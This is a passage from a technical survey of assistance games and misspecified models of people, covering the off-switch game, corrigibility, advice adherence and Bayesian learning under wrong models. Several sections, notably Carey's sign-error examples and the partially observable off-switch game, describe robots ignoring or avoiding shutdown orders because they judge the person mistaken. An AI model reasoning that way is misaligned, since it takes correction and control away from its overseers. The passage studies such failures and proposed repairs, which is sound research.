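Errors in modeling what the person might care about are harder to avoid. Suppose a heater can be set to 16, 20 or 24 degrees, and the robot assumes that people prefer either warmer rooms or cooler ones. Whatever weight it puts on temperature, 20 degrees is never the single best setting, so the robot treats an order for 20 as a mistake. Its model lacks a feature for how close the room is to a comfortable temperature.

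Milli and colleagues simulated a robot with ten possible actions and a reward made up of ten features, then removed some features from the robot's model or added irrelevant ones. When features were missing, the robot obeyed less than it should have and sometimes earned less reward than a robot that obeyed every order. Adding irrelevant features made it obey more than it would have with the correct model, but it still eventually reached the highest possible advantage over the robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

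They also propose a test for missing features. A maximum-likelihood robot should follow almost any first order, because some reward function usually makes that order the best choice. The robot therefore obeys every order at first and checks how often it would have chosen the same action after seeing each order on its own. A share well below 100 per cent suggests that features are missing, so the robot goes on obeying. The heater would fail this test at the first order for 20 degrees. In the simulations, a robot that used ten orders for the test did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

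The test detects only errors that make orders look strange. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a robot that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot treats lighting a low flame and lighting a high flame as the same action, "light the stove", and always produces a high flame. The person lights a low flame every day, and the robot correctly predicts "light the stove" each time, so it passes a test of its predictions. When it lights the stove itself, it burns the food. If the robot could not distinguish shutting down from another action, it could ignore shutdown orders permanently.

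### People who only look unreliable

A robot may underestimate p because of how it collected its evidence. Benavoli and colleagues consider a person who cares about two things, such as price and travel time, but has no fixed way of trading one against the other. If forced to choose between two flats, this person applies whatever weights come to mind and may choose differently next time, even though their preferences are not mistaken.

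For example, suppose a person gives price and travel time equal weight on average, but the weight on price varies between choices with a standard deviation of 0.1. The person will always choose a flat that is better by 0.5 on both counts. If a flat is instead better by 3 on price and worse by 2 on travel time, its average advantage is also 0.5, but the person will choose it only about 84 per cent of the time. A robot that assumes a single noise level will misjudge how reliable the person is in at least one of these comparisons.

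Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty never prefers to defer to someone who appears unreliable in this way. They propose letting people say that neither option is better, and having the robot learn several reward functions instead of one. If the person is rational in this broader sense, no other choice is better for them than deferring on every count. The guarantee is weaker than in the original game, because the robot may have no best choice when the counts conflict. The proof also assumes that the person keeps the existing arrangement unless the new one is clearly better.

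In 1,000 simulations, robots received 30 noisy preferences from a person with a single reward function. Robots that used only their best estimate of the reward never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, even when they only approximated it. The simulated people made exactly the kind of mistakes the robots assumed, so the experiment supports representing uncertainty but does not show what happens when the robot's model of the person is wrong.

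A rational person can also make the wrong decision because they lack information. For example, they may refuse to let an assistant delete a file because they don't know, as the assistant does, that the file has a backup. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, found that when the person and the assistant have different information, an assistant that maximises their shared reward sometimes avoids shutdown even if the person is perfectly rational. Letting them communicate never lowers the reward they can expect, but a limited amount of communication can make the assistant defer less. A designer who wants the assistant always to accept shutdown therefore cannot rely on improving the person's reasoning or their communication with the assistant.

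### A reliable person and a faulty reward model

The results in favour of deferring assume that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct given what it has observed. Carey's main examples remove this assumption. A risky action is worth 2 to half of people and −50 to the rest, while a safe action is worth 1 to everyone. The robot normally learns from a person's orders which group they belong to. But in 10 per cent of robots, a programming error has reversed a sign, so they calculate the value of the risky action as 54 instead of −50. A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders. Because this harms someone in 5 per cent of cases, the average payoff is −1.05 even if everything else goes perfectly.

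Adding an off switch does not help if the robot can decide whether to obey it. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty robot expects at least 2 from continuing. It may understand perfectly that the person wants it to stop, but its reward model implies that the person is mistaken.

The first robot in the earlier example would have the same problem if a sign error turned the −2 into +2. L would then be zero, which raises the threshold for p to 1, because a robot that gives zero probability to harm has no reason to let anyone stop it. Even if the robot knew that the person was right 99 per cent of the time, it would act at once and earn 0.10 instead of 0.69. Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same failure, and that errors in the discount factor can cause related ones.

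Carey then considers several repairs:

- **A hard-coded response to the shutdown order.** The person can order the safe action first and shut the robot down if it disobeys. This earns 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. It fails if the robot can avoid the situation in which the switch works.
- **A large reward for shutting down.** Working robots then shut down too, so nobody gets any benefit from them.
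- **A reward for shutting down equal to what the robot expected from continuing.** This works if avoiding the switch costs the robot something. It fails if avoiding the switch brings even a tiny gain, such as spare parts from the button.

His own proposal combines a small, separately verifiable shutdown module with a robot that has no incentive to disable it. He thinks such a system is feasible but does not construct one. Uncertainty can still make a correctly specified robot more willing to defer, but the proposal is meant to keep the off switch working when the specification is wrong, which is when people are most likely to need it.

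### Making shutdown independent of the robot's beliefs

Later work tries to provide this protection without requiring a correct model of the person's wants. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to an agent that is already trying to maximise the person's reward, and building such an agent is an unsolved problem. It offers a way to modify any goal so that the agent obeys shutdown orders without preventing or causing them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) specifies a small set of separate reward functions in advance, including a penalty for any first move that permanently removes future options. It proves that, in an adapted version of the game Garber and colleagues study, these functions are enough to make the agent corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction.

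Benavoli and colleagues put obedience to a shutdown instruction strictly above the task, so the robot shuts down even if it is sure the person is wrong. It compares two plans by task reward only if both comply equally well with the instruction. Giving the robot a very large bonus for complying instead might not be enough, because the rewards from many tasks could eventually outweigh it.

This removes the threshold for p but introduces a different assumption about people. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the person can be wrong about the task but not about whether they want the robot to shut down, because they consider that preference simple enough for anyone to judge. The toddler in the car is a counterexample. They also assume that a sudden stop will be safe, as when a qualified pilot is ready to take over from an autopilot. They leave the question of how to implement such a priority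 in a trained system for future work.

### Corrigible assistance in one round

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead keep the robot's goal of helping the person and change how it interprets the person's actions. In the block-building task described earlier, the robot that expects literal behaviour cannot be corrected if its initial belief in shape X is below 1/3. The robot that expects teaching takes a block at the side to mean X, however unlikely it first thought X was.

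The robot reaches this interpretation by considering what a person would do alone, how a literal robot would respond, and what a person who anticipated that response would do instead. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies if every goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by signalling. In these cases, the calculation is no harder than planning with a known goal.

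The theorem assumes the person anticipates the literal robot's response, knows the robot's initial beliefs, and almost never makes a mistake. The last condition matters even in the small example. Suppose the robot initially gives X a probability of 1/4, and the imagined literal robot has a rationality level of 1. By the paper's formulas, a block at the side raises the robot's belief in X above one half only if the robot assumes the person's β is above about 1.7. If it assumes a lower β, it still builds Y.

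A robot that assumes a perfect signaller follows every signal, including mistaken ones. If people give the right signal with probability p, it builds the right shape with probability p. If a quarter of people want X, the literal robot builds the right shape 75 per cent of the time, so following the signals produces the right shape more often only when p is above 0.75. The formula for the off-switch game gives the same threshold when G = 0.75 and L = 0.25.

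## Errors in predicting how the person will respond to help

An assistant that advises someone or works with them on a task has to plan around what that person will do next. If its model of the person mispredicts this, the assistant can choose badly even when it knows exactly what the person wants.

### Advice for someone who may not follow it

*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) gives a small example that can be set in a kitchen. A person can make an omelette, worth 0.5, or start a soufflé, which then requires choosing between two ways of folding in the egg whites. The soufflé is worth 1 if they choose the right way and −1 if they choose the wrong one. An expert would make the soufflé. This person normally makes the omelette, and would pick a folding method at random if they started a soufflé. They follow each piece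 of advice with probability α and otherwise do what they would have done without it.

Suppose the assistant recommends what an expert would do at both steps. With probability 1 − α the person ignores the first recommendation and makes the omelette. Otherwise they start the soufflé, which is then worth α on average, because a random choice between 1 and −1 is worth nothing. The expected value is

(1 − α)/2 + α²

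The expert's advice yields more than 0.5 only if α is above 1/2. At α = 0.25 it yields 0.44, so the person would do better with no advice, and the assistant should recommend the omelette.

The assistant only needs to know whether the person's α is above or below 1/2, so mistaking an α of 0.6 for 0.9 doesn't change its decision. If it puts α on the wrong side of 1/2, overestimating loses at most 0.06, while underestimating can lose 0.5. But if a failed soufflé were worth −10, the threshold would rise to 0.91. An assistant that expected perfect obedience from someone with an α of 0.5 would then lose 1.1, while underestimating α would still lose at most 0.5. In Dieckow and Murena's simulations of users crossing a grid with landmarks that attracted or repelled them, the results were worst when the assistant greatly overestimated how often users would accept its suggestions.

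The right recommendation depends on the person's skill as well as their obedience. If someone folds egg whites correctly 80 per cent of the time without help, the soufflé is worth at least 0.6, so the assistant should recommend it at any α.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, study the general case, in which a person mixes the recommended policy with their usual one. They show that even rare departures from the advice can make the outcome arbitrarily worse than both the algorithm's plan and the person's usual practice. For example, if a failed soufflé were worth −1,000, someone who followed 99 per cent of the advice would average about −4. They also prove that the best recommendation changes only at particular levels of adherence. They therefore urge designers to test a system at different levels of adherence before deploying it.

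People sometimes have good reasons to ignore advice. In a field experiment that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite, merchants at a car-parts retailer overrode a decision tool 71 per cent of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.8 per cent. But the overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, perhaps because the tool had little history to work from. A model of human behavior that treats every override as a mistake would be wrong about these products.

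An assistant can also estimate α while it works. Dieckow and Murena's version updates its beliefs about both α and the person's habits, using

P(action) = α × [1 if the action matches the suggestion, otherwise 0] + (1 − α) × π_habit(action)

The assistant learns nothing about α when its suggestion matches a firm habit, because the person would have taken that action anyway. In a grid designed to have strongly repellent areas, this assistant did as well as one that knew the true values when α was 0.3 or less, and much better than one that gave expert advice.

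### People who are still learning what they like

The assistants described so far help someone who already knows what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies people who are still finding out what they want. In each round, a person asks for one of several options, such as one of four new teas. The assistant serves either that tea or another. The person tastes it and learns how good it was, but the assistant sees only the requests.

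If the person already knew their favourite and asked for it most often, an assistant that served their most frequent request would make only a limited number of mistakes, however long the two worked together. The same rule can fail permanently if the person is still learning what they like. Suppose they know that coffee pleases them half the time and are trying a tea that would please them 80 per cent of the time. After a few bad cups of tea, they ask for coffee. Once coffee is their most frequent request, the assistant serves it, and they learn nothing more about the tea. They therefore keep asking for coffee and the assistant keeps serving it, although each cup is 30 percentage points less likely to please them than the tea would be.

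A better rule is to serve the most frequent request, but occasionally try every option, doing so less often over time. Chan and colleagues prove that an assistant following this rule eventually chooses the best option almost always, provided the person asks most often for the option with the best record so far. The designer doesn't need to know how often the person asks for something else.

#### Assistants trained for the wrong learner

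To find out what happens when the assistant expects the wrong kind of learner, Chan and colleagues trained an assistant for each of six simulated people and then paired every assistant with every person. Each game had four options and 50 rounds, and each option paid 1 with an unknown probability and otherwise 0. The six people were:

- greedy: picks the option with the best record, but a random one 10 per cent of the time
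- win-stay: repeats an option that has just paid and otherwise switches at random
- Thompson: picks each option as often as they think it likely to be the best
- credible limit: favours options that might turn out to be good, with some noise
- Gittins: learns almost as well as possible
- informed: knows the best option from the start but sometimes picks at random.

The table gives the change in total reward compared with leaving the person alone. Always choosing the best option would earn about 40.

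| Actual person | Assumed greedy | Assumed win-stay | Assumed Thompson | Assumed credible limit | Assumed Gittins | Assumed informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| greedy | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| win-stay | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| credible limit | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| Gittins | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
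| informed | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 | 1.46 |

Of the 30 mismatched pairs of learner and assistant, 14 did better than the learner alone and 16 did worse. Greedy learners gained only from the assistant trained for them. No assistant helped the Gittins learner, who had little room to improve. Even the matching assistant did slight harm because its training was imperfect.

As the last column shows, an assistant that ignored learning altogether left four of the five kinds of learner worse off than no assistance did. The exception was the credible-limit learner. Chan and colleagues then tried two other arrangements, in which the person and the assistant took turns or the assistant decided each round whether to let the person choose. Ignoring learning was again worse than no assistance in almost every case.

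The opposite mistake was usually harmless. Four of the five assistants that expected a learner still helped the informed person. The assistant trained for greedy learners was the safest choice overall, since it helped everyone except the Gittins learner. Chan and colleagues do not explain why it worked so well for people it wasn't trained to help. They write that the assistant trained for the Gittins learner did harm in every case, but their own figures show that it added 0.74 for the credible-limit learner.

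Ignoring learning also distorts what the assistant believes. An assistant that expected an informed person treated early experiments as settled preferences. After five requests, its beliefs about the options were less accurate than those of an assistant with the correct model, for every kind of learner. For three of the five kinds of learner, its beliefs were worse than the ones it started with.

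Some people who learned worse alone were easier to help than the best learners. A win-stay person learns poorly alone, but each request reveals whether the last option gave a reward, so an assistant that knows this can learn as if it saw the rewards itself. With its help, the win-stay person earned 3.5 less reward than always choosing the best option would have, close to the best unaided learner's shortfall of 3.2. The more the first five requests revealed about the best option, the less reward the person and assistant lost (the correlation was −0.82). None of these simple strategies is a tested description of how people learn.

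#### What a learner's choices reveal

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the learner has *no regret*, meaning that the average reward it loses per step, compared with the best policy, shrinks towards zero. The assistant watches the learner's actions without influencing them.

Watching such a learner guarantees only that the assistant will find the preferred action in each state. Someone who orders soup every day may like only soup, or may like every dish equally and have no reason to change. Both kinds of people have no regret and behave identically, so any guess about how they value the other dishes will be badly wrong for at least one kind, however long the assistant watches.

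Finding the learner's preferred action is easier. In a task with one repeated choice and rewards between 0 and 1, an assistant that recommends the learner's last action loses at most 1 more than the learner does. If the learner loses 100 over 10,000 meals, the assistant loses at most 101. With several states, the assistant can copy the learner's last action in each state, and its extra loss is at most the number of states. Copying no longer works when that action is unavailable, for example when the soup runs out and the assistant has to choose a substitute.

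The frequency of a Boltzmann-rational person's mistakes shows how they value the other actions, so they reveal more about their preferences than someone who learns to stop making mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this is also true of a learner who only gradually settles into Boltzmann-rational behaviour, provided the assistant knows β, the parameter for how strongly the person favours better actions.

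### Eight models of a Minecraft player

Laidlaw and colleagues' work on a house-building assistant gives the most detailed comparison of human models for planning. Only the person sees the plan of the house, and more than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses are possible. The person and the assistant gain a point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and lose a point for each mistake. The assistant's neural network predicts both the finished house and the person's next action. The assistant chooses its moves by simulating many possible continuations, drawing the person's moves from these predictions.

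Training such an assistant requires a simulated person to practise with, and Laidlaw and colleagues built eight. Two were trained by reinforcement learning on the reward alone. One used PPO, which approximates a Boltzmann-rational builder, and the other used AlphaZero, which plans ahead. Three more learned to imitate five real players, who were recorded building 18 houses between them, half alone and half with a human helper. One imitator learned from the solo recordings, one from the assisted recordings and one from both. The last three used piKL, which starts from an imitator and searches for actions that earn more reward while staying close to what the imitator would do.

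The researchers scored each model by cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to each action a real player took. A lower score means better predictions. They also had each model build 1,000 houses alone to compare its pace with real players'.

| Human model | Cross-entropy, player alone | Cross-entropy, player with helper | House completed alone after 10 minutes |
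|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% |
| imitation, solo recordings | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% |
| imitation, assisted recordings | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% |
| imitation, both | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% |
| piKL, solo recordings | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% |
| piKL, assisted recordings | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% |
| piKL, both | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% |
| real players | – | – | 80% |

A cross-entropy of 1.89 means the model typically gave the player's actual move a probability of about 15 per cent. PPO typically gave it about 1 in 200,000.

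Laidlaw and colleagues then trained one assistant with each model and tested every assistant with all eight models, using 100 houses per pairing. They measured how much of each house was completed and how many blocks the simulated person had to place or break. The assistants trained with piKL models did best on both measures, and those trained with PPO and AlphaZero did worst. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the poor results to the assumption that people are rational or Boltzmann-rational.

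Predictive accuracy identified the two worst models but not the best ones. The imitator trained on both sets of recordings predicted real players better than any piKL model did, yet the piKL models produced better assistants. One likely reason is that cross-entropy measures accuracy one move at a time, from positions that real players had reached. An assistant that plans ahead has to chain many predicted moves together, and the imitators' small errors accumulated. After ten minutes the imitators had completed at most 41 per cent of the house, about half as much as real players, so an assistant that practises with them learns to help a slower builder than the people it will work with.

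The same conflict appears when the strength of piKL's search for reward changes. Staying closer to the imitator lowered the cross-entropy from 1.98 to 1.91, but the model completed only 65 per cent of the house in ten minutes. Searching harder made the model faster than real players but raised the cross-entropy to 2.28. The researchers chose the middle setting, which nearly matched people's pace and still predicted them well.

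A weakness of this comparison is that the test partners were the eight models themselves, three of which used piKL. Only one of the eight assistants, the one trained with the piKL model based on both sets of recordings, later worked with real players, so nobody knows whether the eight would rank in the same order with people.

In that study, 16 players each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the piKL-trained assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They rated the helpfulness of the piKL-trained assistant at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the piKL-trained assistant than they did alone. Players were impressed that it learned from corrections, often removing the other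 wrong blocks after a player removed one or two. A human model built from 18 recordings can therefore be good enough to produce a useful assistant, though the results don't show how much of the remaining gap to the expert comes from errors in that model.

### Assistants that see the reward

An assistant needs a much less complete model of the person if it can observe the reward after each round. In the house-building game, such an assistant would learn immediately whether a block belonged where it was placed. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms for this case, in which the assistant keeps a separate record for each action the person can take and learns which response to that action has recently led to high rewards. The assistant needs to know only its own possible actions and the rewards it has seen.

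Over T rounds, the person and the assistant together earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows like T^(3/4). If they agree beforehand on a code that lets the person convey a new policy for the assistant through a series of actions, the shortfall grows only like √T. Ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the number of actions, the shortfalls over 10,000 rounds are 1,000 and 100, or 0.1 and 0.01 per round.

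The 63 per cent reflects a limit on computation. A person with three possible signals can get at most three different responses, so the pair has to choose the three that together satisfy the most of the person's possible wants. This is the maximum coverage problem. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems thought to be intractable.

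The guarantee requires a strong assumption about the person. They too must follow an algorithm, which looks back over their past preferences, works out a good plan for both them and the assistant, and carries out their half. They must also change this plan rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The designer no longer has to model the person's mistakes, but the theorem does not cover a person who makes them.

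The person's preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what the pair has done. In a game with three preferences and two signals, the pair could lose at least 1/6 per round compared with the best pair of policies in hindsight if an opponent could choose the preferences after seeing how the pair had played. Although people are not opponents, their tastes can shift because of the help they receive.

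Outside games, an assistant rarely sees the reward itself. It may see a rating, a complaint or a returned order, and it again needs a model of the person to estimate how much reward each of these indicates.

### When to stay silent and how much to propose

Help can also change how the person responds to later help. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) models a user whose attention to advice falls by 30 per cent each time the advice is unnecessary and recovers when advice prevents a mistake or would have prevented one. After three unnecessary warnings in a row, a user who started out fully attentive has a 34 per cent chance of following the next one.

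In one simulation, the user always decided correctly in familiar situations but only 30 per cent of the time in unfamiliar ones, and the assistant's advice was always right. Overall, the user decided correctly 77 per cent of the time without advice and 85 per cent with constant advice. This rose to 91 per cent when the assistant anticipated that the user would pay less attention if advised constantly, and so stayed silent in familiar situations.

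Steyvers and Mayer also varied the modelled user's characteristics. The best policy was still to advise half the time when they changed the speed at which attention rose and fell from 10 to 50 per cent per step, or the user's accuracy in unfamiliar situations from 0 to 70 per cent. But when accuracy in familiar situations was 80 per cent instead of 90, the best policy was to advise constantly. These results suggest that a designer would gain most from measuring how accurate people are in familiar situations without advice. The model of attention has not been tested on people.

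Dieckow and Murena found similar behaviour when they made users less willing to accept advice over time and let the assistant stay silent. The assistant saved its suggestions for the critical moments.

A person may also reject a good proposal because it is too much work to check. A programmer might turn down a rewrite of a whole program but accept a small patch. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, give the probability of acceptance as

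P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ[ΔV − ρ g(d)]))

Here ΔV is how much the person thinks the proposal improves the work, d is how far it departs from the current version, ρ is how hard the person finds it to judge large changes, and κ is how consistently they respond. g converts distance into effort. Suppose κ is 1, ρ is 0.3 and g(d) is d². A patch with ΔV = 3 and d = 2 has an 86 per cent chance of acceptance, while a rewrite with ΔV = 6 and d = 5 has an 18 per cent chance. The patch has the higher expected gain, 2.6 against 1.1.

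An assistant that ignores the effort of checking the rewrite expects the person to accept it almost every time. If the person refuses, the assistant wrongly takes this as evidence that they want something else. Zhu and colleagues tested this in a simulated task in which the assistant had five proposals to lead a user to one of four goals. When large changes were hard to judge, the assistant that ignored the effort never succeeded. An assistant that learned how much effort each user would accept, but planned only one proposal ahead, succeeded 21.5 per cent of the time. Planning two proposals ahead raised this to 51.5 per cent. When large changes were easier to judge, planning further ahead did not help.

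Looking ahead helps because a refusal can be informative. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under their formula and mild conditions, the proposal that reveals most about ρ is always one the person will probably reject. In their worked example, the person would accept it only about 17 per cent of the time. An assistant that always makes the proposal most likely to succeed will therefore learn slowly how large a change the person can judge. The simulated users followed the same formula the assistant assumed, so the experiments do not show how well the method would work with people who reject proposals for other reasons.

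## What more evidence does under a wrong model

An assistant that works with someone for months sees many of their choices, and this evidence sometimes corrects a wrong human model. But Berk proved in 1966 that a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all false concentrates its belief on those with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. If a single hypothesis fits best, the learner becomes certain of it, even if it fits badly.

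Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives a short derivation for two hypotheses, A and B. Each observation adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to the learner's log odds. Over many independent observations, the average addition approaches D_B − D_A, where D_A is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the one that A predicts. If the learner initially gives A a probability of p, then after t observations it gives A a probability of about

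1 / (1 + [(1 − p)/p] exp(−t(D_B − D_A)))

Only the difference between the two divergences matters, because Bayes' rule compares hypotheses with each other and cannot reject them all. In Liang's example, a signal appears two-thirds of the time, while A predicts four-fifths and B predicts a half. The divergence is 0.049 for A and 0.057 for B, so the learner becomes certain of A. Because the difference is so small, a learner that starts undecided typically needs about 580 observations to become 99 per cent sure.

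If two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, the learner may never settle on one. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, describe someone who tosses a fair coin but believes that it lands heads either 25 or 75 per cent of the time. Their belief swings forever between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

### Watching the same person choose many times

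In the choice between tea and coffee, suppose that the person wants coffee, β is 2, and the tea is always nearer, which adds b = 2 to its appeal. They pick tea 88 per cent of the time. An assistant that ignores nearness adds 2 to its log odds for tea when they pick tea and subtracts 2 when they pick coffee. On average, each choice adds

0.88 × 2 − 0.12 × 2 ≈ 1.52

After ten choices, an assistant that began undecided typically gives coffee a probability of about one in four million. Even if it began 99.9 per cent sure of coffee, it would typically favour tea after five choices.

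An assistant with the correct model learns the truth from the same behaviour, though more slowly. When the person picks tea, the assistant's log odds move only 0.12 towards tea, because almost anyone would take the nearer drink. Picking coffee moves the log odds 3.88 towards coffee. On average, each choice moves them 0.35 towards coffee.

Checking the wrong model's predictions would not expose the error, because the assistant expects someone who wants tea to pick it 88 per cent of the time, and this person does.

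With β = 2, the log odds shift towards tea by 2 tanh(b − 1) on average, which is zero at b = 1. When b is above 1, a person who wants coffee picks tea more often than coffee, and so fails the earlier test of the most frequent action. The table shows the results for an assistant that starts undecided and ignores nearness.

| Effect of nearness, b | Person picks tea | Average change in log odds per choice | Choices until the assistant is typically 99% sure | Long-run belief |
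|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 1.52 towards coffee | 3 | coffee |
| 0.5 | 27% | 0.92 towards coffee | 5 | coffee |
| 0.9 | 45% | 0.20 towards coffee | 23 | coffee |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | – | never settles |
| 1.1 | 55% | 0.20 towards tea | 23 | tea |
| 2 | 88% | 1.52 towards tea | 3 | tea |

Below the tipping point, the error's effect eventually disappears as the assistant sees more choices, but this can take a long time. At b = 0.9, the assistant still has a 41 per cent chance of favouring tea after five choices and a 16 per cent chance after 101.

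Above the tipping point, more evidence leads the assistant to stop asking the question that protected the person. After one observation, the assistant about to order 250 cups, with a prior of 0.6 for coffee, still asked which drink the person wanted. Four tea picks in a row raise its belief in tea to 0.9995. It then expects to waste only 0.13 cups by guessing, less than the 0.2 lost by asking, so it orders 250 cups of tea. But a person who wants coffee picks tea four times in a row 60 per cent of the time. With the correct model, the assistant would be only 52 per cent sure of tea and would ask.

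If the assistant allows for the possibility that nearness matters, it can avoid false certainty even if it never learns which drink the person wants. Suppose it considers b = 0 and b = 2 equally likely. In the long run, two explanations remain. Either the person wants tea and nearness has no effect, or they want coffee and nearness has a strong effect. Both predict that they will pick tea 88 per cent of the time, so the assistant stays undecided however long it watches, and it asks which drink they want. But if it initially gives b = 2 a probability of only 10 per cent, it ends up 90 per cent sure that they want tea and serves it without asking.

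In a related result that Liang describes, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz show that two people who are slightly unsure how reliable a signal is can watch the same endless sequence of signals and never agree. If each were certain of the signal's reliability, they would eventually agree, even if they assumed different reliabilities.

### When actions shape the evidence

In the examples so far, the tea was nearer to the person regardless of what the assistant believed. Now suppose the assistant sets out the tray and, as a convenience, puts the drink it thinks the person wants nearer to them. Its belief then affects which drink the person picks, which in turn affects its belief.

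Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define the situations in which such a loop can come to rest. Let σ(a) be the share of the time that a learner takes action a, and let K(σ, θ) be the average KL divergence between the real consequences of its actions and those that hypothesis θ predicts:

K(σ, θ) = Σ_a σ(a) D(real consequences of a ‖ consequences of a predicted by θ)

A pattern of actions σ is a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* if some belief makes every action in the pattern optimal and gives positive probability only to hypotheses that minimise K(σ, θ). Unlike an ordinary Nash equilibrium, it doesn't require the learner's belief about the consequences to be correct. Esponda and Pouzo proved that if a learner's behaviour settles down, it settles into a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

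The tray has two such equilibria in which the assistant always does the same thing.

| Nearer drink | Person who wants coffee picks tea | Assistant's best-fitting belief | Drink it then puts nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 88% | wants tea | tea |
| coffee | 0.2% | wants coffee | coffee |

In the first row, the assistant is permanently wrong, and its own trays keep producing evidence for its mistaken belief. It has an 86 per cent chance of ending up in this state if it starts 60 per cent sure of tea, but only a 0.2 per cent chance if it starts 60 per cent sure of coffee. So a small difference in the initial belief has a lasting effect, which could not happen when the tea was always nearer.

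What the assistant learns depends on how often it has set out each kind of tray. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, proved more generally that long-run beliefs depend on the frequency of past actions. If someone else set out the trays and put tea nearer less than 57 per cent of the time, the assistant would eventually learn that the person wants coffee. Alternating which drink is nearer would therefore correct the assistant's belief, even though its model would still ignore nearness.

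#### Which outcomes can last

Some Berk-Nash equilibria cannot last, because several explanations may fit the learner's evidence equally well. An equilibrium needs only one best-fitting belief that supports the action, but a real learner's belief can swing between tied explanations, as it did with the fair coin, until the action no longer seems best. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2020) proves that only *uniform* equilibria can be long-run outcomes. Roughly, the action must remain optimal whichever tied explanation the learner comes to believe.

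An equilibrium is *uniformly strict* if its action is the single best choice under every best-fitting belief. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that suitable initial beliefs can make the learner as likely as one wants to settle at such an equilibrium. If the learner also thinks that its actions don't affect what it observes, it has some chance of settling there from any initial belief. The assistant with the tray is this kind of learner, since it thinks that placement doesn't affect what people pick. Both rows of the table are uniformly strict equilibria, so the assistant could end up at either one, whether it starts well or badly.

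Some learners never settle on one action. In an example from Esponda and Pouzo, a shop sells 34 units at a price of 2 and 2 units at a price of 10, so the lower price earns 68 and the higher one 20. The shopkeeper assumes sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but considers only lines too flat to fit both prices. While they charge 2, the best-fitting line predicts that a price of 10 would earn 100, so they raise the price. While they charge 10, every best-fitting line predicts that a price of 2 would earn between 53.6 and 60, so they lower it again.

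In the only equilibrium, the shopkeeper charges 10 one time in 36. They never stop changing the price, but they earn 66.7 on average, only 2 per cent less than the maximum. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto found that in some examples of this kind, the learner keeps switching actions but the share of time spent on each one settles. *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs* (Li and Oikonomou, 2024) proves that the shares settle for nearly all sets of beliefs when a short-sighted learner has two actions. With three or more actions, the shares may also keep changing.

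#### Right on the margin

A wrong model can also lead to exactly the right action. Esponda and Pouzo consider a worker who doesn't realise that their tax rate rises with income. Suppose the worker pays 0.1x² in tax on an income of x, and the effort of earning it is as bad for them as losing another 0.1x². They do best to earn 2.5, which leaves them with 1.25 after subtracting both tax and effort.

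One worker believes that the tax is a fixed percentage of income. They learn their average rate, 0.1x, and treat it as the rate on the next unit they earn, so they earn 3.33, which leaves them with 1.11. Another worker believes that the tax is a fixed amount plus a fixed percentage. The percentage that best fits their experience is the true rate on the next unit, 0.2x, so they earn 2.5. This worker is also wrong about the tax schedule, but has the correct value for the one number that determines the decision.

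*Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) extends the theory to actions that change the learner's later circumstances. In one example, a worker doesn't realise that they are more likely to lose their job when other jobs are scarce. They do most of their searching in bad times, become too pessimistic about finding work, and accept wages that are too low. In such settings, the learner can calculate that experimenting has negative value, which cannot happen when learning is the only link between decisions.

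### A mistake that feeds itself

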